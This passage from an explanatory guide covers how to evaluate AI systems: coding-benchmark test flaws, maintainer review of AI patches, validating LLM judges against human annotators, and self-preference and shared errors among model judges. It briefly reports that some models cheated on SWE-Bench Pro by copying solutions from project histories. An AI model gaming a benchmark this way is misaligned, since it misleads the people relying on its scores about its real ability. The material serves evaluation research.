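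Consistency is not enough either, because a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Tencent asked ten annotators to score 651 translations from 0 to 100, and had its own rubric-based judge, TransRubric, score each one ten times. The standard deviation of the scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points among the annotators but only 3.3 among the judge's runs. The comparison was uneven because it set ten different people against repeated runs of one judge. TransRubric agreed with expert-revised scores on which of two translations was better only 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores.

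### Running the code

Anyone who runs the same software test should get the same result, but code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent for a function that calculates a single dose of paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. The tests check that it returns 150 mg for a 10 kg child and 300 mg for a 20 kg child. A function that multiplies the weight by 15 and ignores the maximum passes both tests, but it would return 1,200 mg for an 80 kg teenager.

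Tests can also reject correct code. If the tests call `child_dose` but the instructions don't specify that name, a correct function named `dose_for_child` will fail.

Each task in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, is based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and that a programmer later fixed (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if its code change passes every test.

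OpenAI published a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

A project may not want code that passes the tests. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, judged AI-written patches. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told which patches came from people and which from AI. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

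Maintainers might reject some patches just because they are strict or disagree with one another. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

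Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. But maintainers may have recognised some human patches, since these were already in the projects' code. That would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse than they should. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

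Judging by the maintainers' reasons, the gap has more than one cause. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Better tests would catch more of the functional errors, but an evaluator who cares about code quality or conventions needs a different metric. The mix of faults also varied between models. GPT-5's code was considerably worse in quality than the Anthropic models' code, so comparing them on tests alone would make GPT-5 look better than it should.

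METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt at each task, while human programmers usually get feedback and revise their work. Better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. The study covered only one benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the models' patches easier to accept.

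METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When it checked 27 tasks, it found only one where an acceptable patch had failed. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 to 43 points. Models also appeared to be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. METR considers this evidence weak, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

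Acceptance by a maintainer is not a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 patches met their standard, but 9 brought no significant improvement or made things worse. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of AI agents' attempts to tidy up existing code, and many of the merged changes introduced new problems that an automatic checker could detect. A maintainer's decision is good evidence that code suits the project, but timing the code is better evidence that it is fast.

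### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these 138 tasks, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One task was to write a tool that recognises a certain kind of note in Python code, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, a programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

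The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, because OpenAI did not audit the others. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Choosing tasks this way also made the engineers more likely to find tests that reject correct code, which make models fail, than tests that accept wrong code. Those tests let models pass, so they are mostly in the tasks that OpenAI left out.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether SWE-bench Verified accepts wrong patches by adding tests aimed at code the original tests missed and at plausible but wrong solutions. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches written in an unexpected way, so someone has to check for that too.

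OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix may use the function name that the instructions left out, so it may pass even a test that rejects most correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

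In this audit, an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before seeing the filter's analysis. They referred disagreements for further review. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

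The other 445 tasks did not get this deeper review. If 5% of them were also broken, that would add about 22 tasks and raise the engineers' figure to 37%. OpenAI could have estimated the share of unflagged tasks that were broken by having the engineers review a random sample of them. Mixing that sample with the flagged tasks would also have shown how often engineers call a task broken when nobody has flagged it.

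OpenAI tests its own models on these benchmarks, so it benefits if their failures can be blamed on faulty tests. But its second audit also cast doubt on the models' successes. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of the 80.3 percentage points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, a flaw the engineers reported more than twice as often as the agents did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

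Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that benchmark makers should publish the results of such audits, along with any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the tasks that pass the audit. The second score is especially useful because readers can see whether the flaws affect the comparison they care about.

### A way to choose

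An evaluator should start by stating the property to measure, in words that do not mention any metric. "Passes the tests" and "a maintainer would accept it" are different properties, and much of the confusion about coding benchmarks comes from treating the first as the second. The next step is to find the cheapest check that follows the property closely enough for the decision at hand, and to name what that check will miss. For the health assistant, this might give:

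| Property | Cheapest useful check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right maximum dose when asked | Compare the number with the correct one | The right number in dangerous advice |
| Puts urgent warnings first | A rubric with a compulsory criterion | Warnings that the user did not need |
| Summarises a conversation without leaving out important facts | A checklist of the facts in that conversation | Facts that the assistant made up |
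| Is easier to understand than the old version | Pairwise comparisons by users | Mistakes that users don't notice |
| Calculates doses correctly | Program tests, including very low and very high weights | Weights and units that nobody thought to test |

Finally, the evaluator should have people judge a sample of outputs to measure how often the check is wrong. Suppose the makers check for urgent warnings with a program that looks for the word "ambulance" in the first sentence. It passes 900 of 1,000 replies to people with chest pain. A pharmacist reads 100 of the passes and rejects 8, including one that begins "You don't need an ambulance." The pharmacist also reads 50 of the 100 failures and accepts 10, most of which say "call 999" instead. The makers now know roughly how often the program passes bad replies and fails good ones. If they had read only the failures, as OpenAI did in its first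 audit, they would have missed the bad replies that passed, which are the more dangerous mistake.

Evaluators should take a separate sample for each version of the assistant they compare. If the program overrates both versions equally, it may still rank them correctly. But if the new version has started to mention ambulances in every first sentence, the program will give it a higher score whether or not its advice has improved.

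## Testing whether a language model can replace human annotators

LLM judges scored individual translations better than older metrics did, so the makers of the health assistant might want one to label replies "safe" or "unsafe" instead of pharmacists. The usual check is to count how often the judge matches the majority human label on a sample of replies. Suppose three pharmacists label 200 replies and the judge matches the majority on 168 of them, or 84%. The makers can't tell from this figure alone whether the judge is good enough.

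### How well would another person do?

Suppose each pharmacist chooses the right label 85% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of three is then right 93.9% of the time, so even a judge that never made a mistake would match the majority only about 94% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate pharmacist would match it 81% of the time (0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061). The judge's 84% is therefore better than a typical pharmacist's score, and implies that it chooses the right label about 89% of the time.

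The makers could easily get the opposite result by scoring the three pharmacists against their own majority label. Each pharmacist would match it 87% of the time, which would make the judge look worse than the pharmacists. That comparison is unfair to the judge because each pharmacist's vote helped decide the label. A fair comparison leaves out one pharmacist at a time and checks how well that pharmacist and the judge each match the other two.

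### Easy items raise the score

A judge's accuracy also depends on how many items in the sample are easy. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional scriptwriters wrote conversations about everyday tasks, such as following a recipe. Models then wrote their own versions of each turn. Five annotators compared each version with the scriptwriter's for content and style, and decided whether it was a reasonable thing to say next.

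The annotators' average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Subasic and colleagues then checked how often LLM judges chose the label that had won the most votes:

| Annotators who chose the winning label | Judge answering yes or no | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Three or four | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
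| Two | 0.755 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

A judge with the accuracies in the yes-or-no column would score 0.92 on a collection where annotators were unanimous about 90% of items and three or four agreed about the rest, but 0.83 if they were unanimous about only 25%. Evaluators often clean up data by dropping items without clear agreement. If they do this before testing a judge, they will overstate how well it does on the items they dropped.

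When there are only two options, at least three of five people must choose the same one, so the bottom row has to come from the longer rating scales. The human figures and the yes-or-no figures are therefore not comparable, and the table doesn't show that the yes-or-no judge did better than people on the most divided items.

Some of the fall in accuracy is also unavoidable. If only two of five annotators chose the winning label, another five might well have picked a different winner, and a judge can't reliably predict such a close vote. Low accuracy on divided items is a reason to examine them, but only weak evidence that the judge misread them.

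### Approving a verdict or choosing a label

Some researchers check a judge by showing people its verdicts and asking whether they approve. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tested models on 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. GPT-5-Mini graded the answers against checklists. Four annotators then rated how appropriate its judgments of 250 answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 and call the judge "human-aligned".

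The annotators noticed some bad verdicts, mostly ones where the judge matched keywords superficially or was too lenient. But approving a verdict is a weaker test than reaching the same one independently. Suppose a pharmacist considers 70 of 100 replies clear and thinks either label would be defensible for the other 30. The judge chooses the same label as the pharmacist would for all 70 clear replies, but for only 15 of the others. The pharmacist would approve all 100 verdicts but would have reached only 85 of them independently.

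People do approve of labels they would not choose, as two annotators did in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study.

Choi and colleagues also had four LLM judges grade the same 250 answers. The judges agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.87), so the scores depend little on which of the four does the grading, though the scores could still be wrong.

Seeing a verdict may also change what people think, an effect known as anchoring. A pharmacist will look for an omission after reading "unsafe, because the reply omits a side effect", but might stop looking after reading "safe". A confident verdict from a judge could sway annotators much as knowing the outcome swayed the Dutch supervisors of trainee doctors.

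The makers can measure this effect on their own annotators by showing the judge's verdict with 100 randomly chosen replies and hiding it for another 100. If the pharmacists agree with the judge on 91 of the first group and 78 of the second, showing the verdict probably raised agreement, by an estimated 13 percentage points, although with samples this small the increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 23. The makers should report the 78%. They could also include some verdicts they know are wrong and count how many the pharmacists correct.

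Showing annotators the judge's verdicts can still make sense once the judge is in use, since it saves time and lets people fix obvious mistakes. But labels collected this way are poor evidence that the judge can work without annotators.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with independent labels, an evaluator needs a way to decide when a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that annotator or the judge agrees more with the remaining annotators.

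Suppose the evaluator leaves out the third pharmacist. For each of 100 replies, the judge's score is the share of the other two pharmacists who chose the same label as the judge. The evaluator scores the third pharmacist the same way. The two scores are equal on 80 replies, the judge's is higher on 12, and the pharmacist's is higher on 8. Calderon and colleagues count ties in favour of both, so the judge did at least as well as the pharmacist on 92% of replies, and the pharmacist did at least as well as the judge on 88%.

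A judge costs much less than a pharmacist, so the makers may accept one that is slightly worse. They choose a margin ε in advance and test whether

ρ(judge) > ρ(annotator) − ε

where each ρ is one of those two shares. With a margin of 0.1, the test compares 0.92 with 0.78, and the difference is statistically significant. Without a margin, it would compare 0.92 with 0.88, and the difference could easily be chance.

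The evaluator then leaves out each of the other pharmacists in turn and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, here two of the three. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement when mistakes would have serious consequences.

Easy items can help a judge pass this test too. Suppose the third pharmacist scores higher than the judge on 25 of the 100 replies and lower on 5. The gap is 20 percentage points, so the judge fails. If the makers add 900 replies that everyone labels the same way, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the judge passes, although it is no better on the difficult replies. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for collections where one label is much more common, as "safe" would be here.

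The original test was tried on ten datasets, with six models and four ways of writing the prompt. On nine of them, at least one model passed. This count is generous because the models had up to 24 chances to pass on each dataset.

### Swapping one label at a time

The alternative annotator test is hard to use when many people each label a few items, as crowdworkers often do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, whose team includes all three inventors of the original test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet its requirements. Their new version, AltRA-Test, does not need to know who gave which label. It needs only three or more human labels for each item, and it works like this:

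1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the labelled replies, as for a confidence interval around kappa.
2. For each reply, draw three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the human panel, and replace one randomly chosen label for each reply with the judge's label. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each panel, and subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's.
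5. Add a margin to the result, to allow for a small loss of agreement.
6. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero, which means that about 95% of them or more are positive.

The margin is

ε = *c* × (*k*₀ / *k*) × (1 − *R*)

where *R* is the human panel's alpha and *k* is the number of labels per reply in each panel. The constant *c* is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the evaluator will accept in a panel of *k*₀ people. Omar and colleagues recommend *c* = 0.1 and use *k*₀ = 3. With three labels per reply, the mixed panel can therefore have up to 10% more disagreement than the human panel. With ten labels per reply, replacing one of them has a smaller effect on alpha, so the formula multiplies the margin by 3/10.

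Suppose the makers run the test on 100 replies, and about half of the labels in every panel are "unsafe". Three of the repetitions might look like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split votes in the human panel | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Split votes in the mixed panel | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| Human panel's alpha | 0.734 | 0.761 | 0.708 |
| Mixed panel's alpha | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.668 |
| Change | +0.053 | −0.013 | −0.040 |
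| Margin | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Change plus margin | +0.080 | +0.011 | −0.011 |

In the first repetition, the judge agreed with the pharmacists more than the labels it replaced did. Agreement fell by less than the margin in the second repetition and by more than the margin in the third. The judge would fail the test if agreement fell by more than the margin in over about 5% of the repetitions.

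A judge can therefore fail because it is worse than a pharmacist or because the sample is too small to show that it isn't. Omar and colleagues studied this in a simulation where they knew the correct labels. Judges that were more accurate than the simulated annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. The simulated items had four possible labels, and tasks with only two, such as "safe" and "unsafe", need more items.

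The test also did well on a set of photographs with known labels. The human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate judges, but people rarely have good reason to disagree about what a photograph shows. The test is harder to check on questions that have no correct answer.

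### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of judge and dataset. When prompted to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the total to 95 (47.3%).

The second figure probably overstates how often an evaluator should expect a judge to pass, because a judge that should fail has several chances to pass by luck. If each attempt had a 5% risk of a false pass and the attempts were independent, the risk of at least one false pass in five attempts would be 23%. The real risk is likely smaller, since every attempt used the same items. Taking the majority vote of three prompts, which an evaluator can decide to do in advance, gives a fairer figure: judges passed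 in 83 pairs (41.3%).

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and replacing one human label with a judge's lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Good results on other tasks are therefore not enough reason to trust a judge to rate medical advice.

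In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the judge than without it, so the judge seems to have been closer to the annotators' shared view than a typical annotator was. For a team that wants one label per item, using the judge is therefore better than hiring another annotator from the same group.

### What a pass leaves open

A judge can pass the test while missing a minority's views, because the test pools labels from all annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. Judges that followed the large group usually passed, but those that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated.

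The researchers found a possible real case in DICES-350, a set of conversations that people had rated for safety. Four judges passed when the test used everyone's labels. When the researchers repeated the test for each of 13 groups of annotators, divided by age, education, gender and race, only one judge passed for every group. The other three all failed for Latinx annotators.

A judge may fail a test only because there was too little evidence for a pass, and a judge that takes 13 tests has many chances to fail one. Three judges failed for the same group, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all three were compared with the same annotators' labels, including any careless ones. Still, the pooled test showed no sign of a problem, so developers who care how a group of users sees their assistant need to test for that group.

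An evaluator who wants to preserve disagreement could use a version of AltRA-Test that also fails judges that raise agreement by more than the margin. A judge that always gives the most common opinion makes the labels look more uniform than people's views are.

A pass also means little when the annotators hardly agree. The margin grows as human agreement falls. In the simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha was below 0.1. Human agreement was 0.12 or lower in at least five of the 20 datasets, most of which asked people which of several images, videos or voices they preferred. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

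The test also cannot detect mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. If most annotators think St John's wort is harmless, a judge that makes the same mistake will match their answers better than a pharmacist who knows that the herb can make the contraceptive pill less effective.

### When more than one label is acceptable

These tests normally use one label from each annotator for each item. A pharmacist who thinks either label would be reasonable still has to pick one, and so does the judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the published version of their paper on missing gold labels. They recommend letting people and judges mark every label they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set".

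Forced choice is a problem because people and models may break ties differently. One pharmacist might call every doubtful reply unsafe as a precaution, while another might call the same replies safe. Models also differ in how they break ties. When models judged whether summaries were fluent and chose the negative label, some would also have accepted the positive label about 10% of the time, and others more than half of the time.

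Suppose 50 of 100 replies are clearly safe, 20 are clearly unsafe, and pharmacists consider both labels reasonable for the other 30. When the pharmacists have to choose one label, they call those 30 safe. The makers want to hold back any reply that could reasonably count as unsafe, which means 50 replies, the 20 clearly unsafe ones and those 30.

Judge A separates the clear replies from the doubtful ones without error, but labels the doubtful ones unsafe when it must choose one label. Judge B labels the doubtful ones safe, as the pharmacists do, but also labels 10 of the clearly unsafe replies safe. When Judge B can choose both labels, it does so for only 10 of the 30 doubtful replies, and it still labels the same 10 clearly unsafe replies as "safe" only.

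| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same forced choice as the pharmacists | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right decision about holding back the reply | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The usual check would select judge B, which would let through 30 replies that the makers wanted to stop.

When annotators and the judge give response sets, marking every label they find acceptable, the evaluator can compare how often each label is accepted by the annotators and by the judge over repeated runs. If 80% of pharmacists accept "safe" for a reply and 60% accept "unsafe", while the judge accepts "safe" in 90% of its answers and "unsafe" in 20%, the squared error is (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.17. The error also rises when a judge marks both labels on a clear reply, so a judge can't get a perfect score by accepting everything.

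Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They used different measures of agreement to select a model as the judge, then checked how well it filtered outputs or estimated how many had a given property. Judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on how often someone who chose a negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate people's response sets using a range of assumed rates. When the rate was low, the best measures based on forced choices did nearly as well as those based on response sets. The experiments show that the usual check can select a much worse judge, but finding out how often it does would require response sets collected from real people.

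Marking every reasonable label (a "response set") takes annotators more effort, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest easier alternatives. An evaluator can tell annotators how to break ties, or add a clearly defined "maybe" option. If forced-choice labels already exist, the evaluator can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small subset of items and use them to estimate the missing response sets. In their experiments, a subset of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

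### A validation protocol

For the health assistant, the makers could test a judge as follows:

1. **Fix the judge first.** Choose the model, prompt and margin using a separate set of replies. If several prompts seem promising, pick one or combine their votes before starting the test.
2. **Draw a large enough sample.** Take at least 200 random replies from each version of the assistant, with three or more human labels per reply. If few replies are unsafe, add a second sample that contains more of them and report its results separately.
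3. **Collect the labels blind.** Hide the judge's verdicts, the other annotators' labels and the version of the assistant. Ask each pharmacist to mark every label they consider reasonable, and then the one they would choose.
4. **Measure the human baseline.** Score each pharmacist against the others, score the judge in the same way, and run AltRA-Test. If the pharmacists' alpha is below 0.2, find out why they disagree before testing any judge.
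5. **Break down the results.** Report them separately for unanimous and divided replies, and for each version of the assistant. A judge that is more lenient towards one version can reverse the comparison, and self-preference is one possible reason for such leniency.
6. **Read the disagreements.** Have a pharmacist who did not label the sample compare the judge's label with the majority label, without knowing which is which.

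In the example at the start of this section, the judge differed from the majority on 32 of 200 replies. Suppose the new pharmacist prefers the judge's label on 9 of them, prefers the majority's on 14, and finds both reasonable on the other 9. If 11 of the judge's 14 apparent mistakes involve drug interactions, the makers could keep pharmacists for replies about drug interactions and let the judge label the rest. The new pharmacist should also read some of the 168 replies on which the judge and the majority agreed, in case both were wrong.

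A judge that fails the test may still be useful if the makers correct the final score for its known errors. A pass applies only to the model, prompt and kind of question tested, so the makers should repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

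## Bias when models grade themselves or each other

Suppose the makers of the health assistant built it on one company's model and now want that model to grade the assistant's replies alongside a rival's. The model may have self-preference bias, a tendency to score its own outputs, or those of a closely related model, higher than their quality warrants. High scores for its own replies don't prove bias, because those replies may be better. To check for bias, the makers need a standard independent of the model, such as labels from pharmacists or a program that checks the answers.

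Suppose pharmacists find 100 unsafe replies from each of two assistants, one of which is also the judge. If the judge passes 30 from each, it is lenient but shows no self-preference. If it passes 30 of its own and 20 of the other assistant's, it is 50% more likely to pass its own unsafe replies.

### Biased or just unsure?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, though those answers were often better. Models also favoured some of their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they had answered badly.

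Those cases may not show bias either. A model that can't solve a problem will also have trouble judging solutions to it. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, just as it would anyone else's.

Because of this possibility, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to prefer its own answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference as self-preference. On 20 maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B was 54% likely to prefer its own wrong answers and about 34% likely to prefer other models' wrong answers, so its self-preference was 20 percentage points.

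Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Judges varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its measured bias on a general-knowledge test, while GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own. About half of the results were still statistically significant with the control applied. Many earlier estimates were therefore much too high, but some judges do favour their own outputs.

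A judge might still be unusually likely to favor its own mistake, because the reasoning that produced the mistake also makes it look right. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, and got similar results. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges need separate tests.

### Self-preference with objective criteria

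Clear criteria don't remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one another's outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and others were software tests, for which the judge had to read the code and predict whether it would pass.

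The researchers divided each judge's rate of wrongly passing its own outputs by its rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' outputs, counting only criteria that the outputs had failed. In the pharmacists' example, this ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. On the software tests, six of the 12 judges had ratios above 1.5, so they were over 50% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. On the instructions, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

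GPT-5's ratio needs careful interpretation because the model judged 97% of the software tests correctly, and the code it got wrong probably came from harder problems. When Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group.

Even after grouping by difficulty, another possible explanation is that GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when writing the code and again when judging it. The score is too high either way, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Replacing the judge with another model won't help if that model shares the misunderstanding.

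Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench, whose criteria no program can check. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of five models from different families. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points out of 100 more than the panel did. Gemma was a weak judge, but GPT-5 also gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points, which could change the order of leading models.

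Only six of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own outputs on HealthBench, and both Llama models graded their own outputs more harshly than others'. The bias was stronger for criteria about what a reply should not do, communication, or emergency referrals. A health assistant's rubric would contain many of these. The study used a panel of models as its standard, so it can't detect a bias that most of the panel shared.

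### Judges ranking medical answers

The newest medical evidence comes from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked that same answer. All eight judges favoured themselves, including these four:

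| Judge | Comparisons its own answer won in its ranking | Places higher than other judges put its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |

Win rates alone are a poor measure of bias because they also depend on the quality of the answers. Claude would look the most biased by that measure and Qwen the least, but the other judges also ranked Claude's answers highly, so most of its wins were deserved. Qwen's answers were weak, and it usually ranked them low, but still higher than the other judges did.

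A judge's scores and rankings can also show opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. A judge that marks every answer strictly can favour its own answers and still give them low scores.

The other seven judges are an outside standard, but they may be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol can identify a drug interaction that the others miss, it will mention the interaction in its answers and favor answers that mention it. It would then appear biased toward its own answers even though its judgments were correct. Doctors' rankings could show whether the preference reflects bias or better judgment, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review.

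### Does the judge need to know who wrote the answer?

When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. The judges were therefore mostly responding to something in the answers, perhaps the style or the kind of evidence.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. When the choices were unlabelled, Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference after adjusting for quality and strictness. This result depends partly on the analysis. A simpler statistical model showed a bias of 0.18 points, which disappeared after excluding two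 judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

Judges scored a set of ingredients 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited it to another language model. Whether the label was true made no clear difference.

The two studies used different labels, which may explain why only one found that labels increased self-preference. Ansari and colleagues showed model names, and a model may not know which name is its own. The other study used the label "Your own selection", so the model didn't need to recognize its name.

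### Judges that share mistakes

A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of less accurate models, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

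Models that judge free-text answers also favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model's mistakes were to the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

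Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Shared mistakes weaken a panel of judges. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of the health assistant's replies. In one panel, their errors are independent. In the other, all three make the same mistake on 6% of replies, perhaps because they don't know about certain drug interactions, and their remaining errors are independent. For 1,000 replies, the expected results are:

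| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies each judge gets wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Replies the majority gets wrong | 28 | 65 |
| Replies on which all three agree | 730 | 885 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 1 | 60 |

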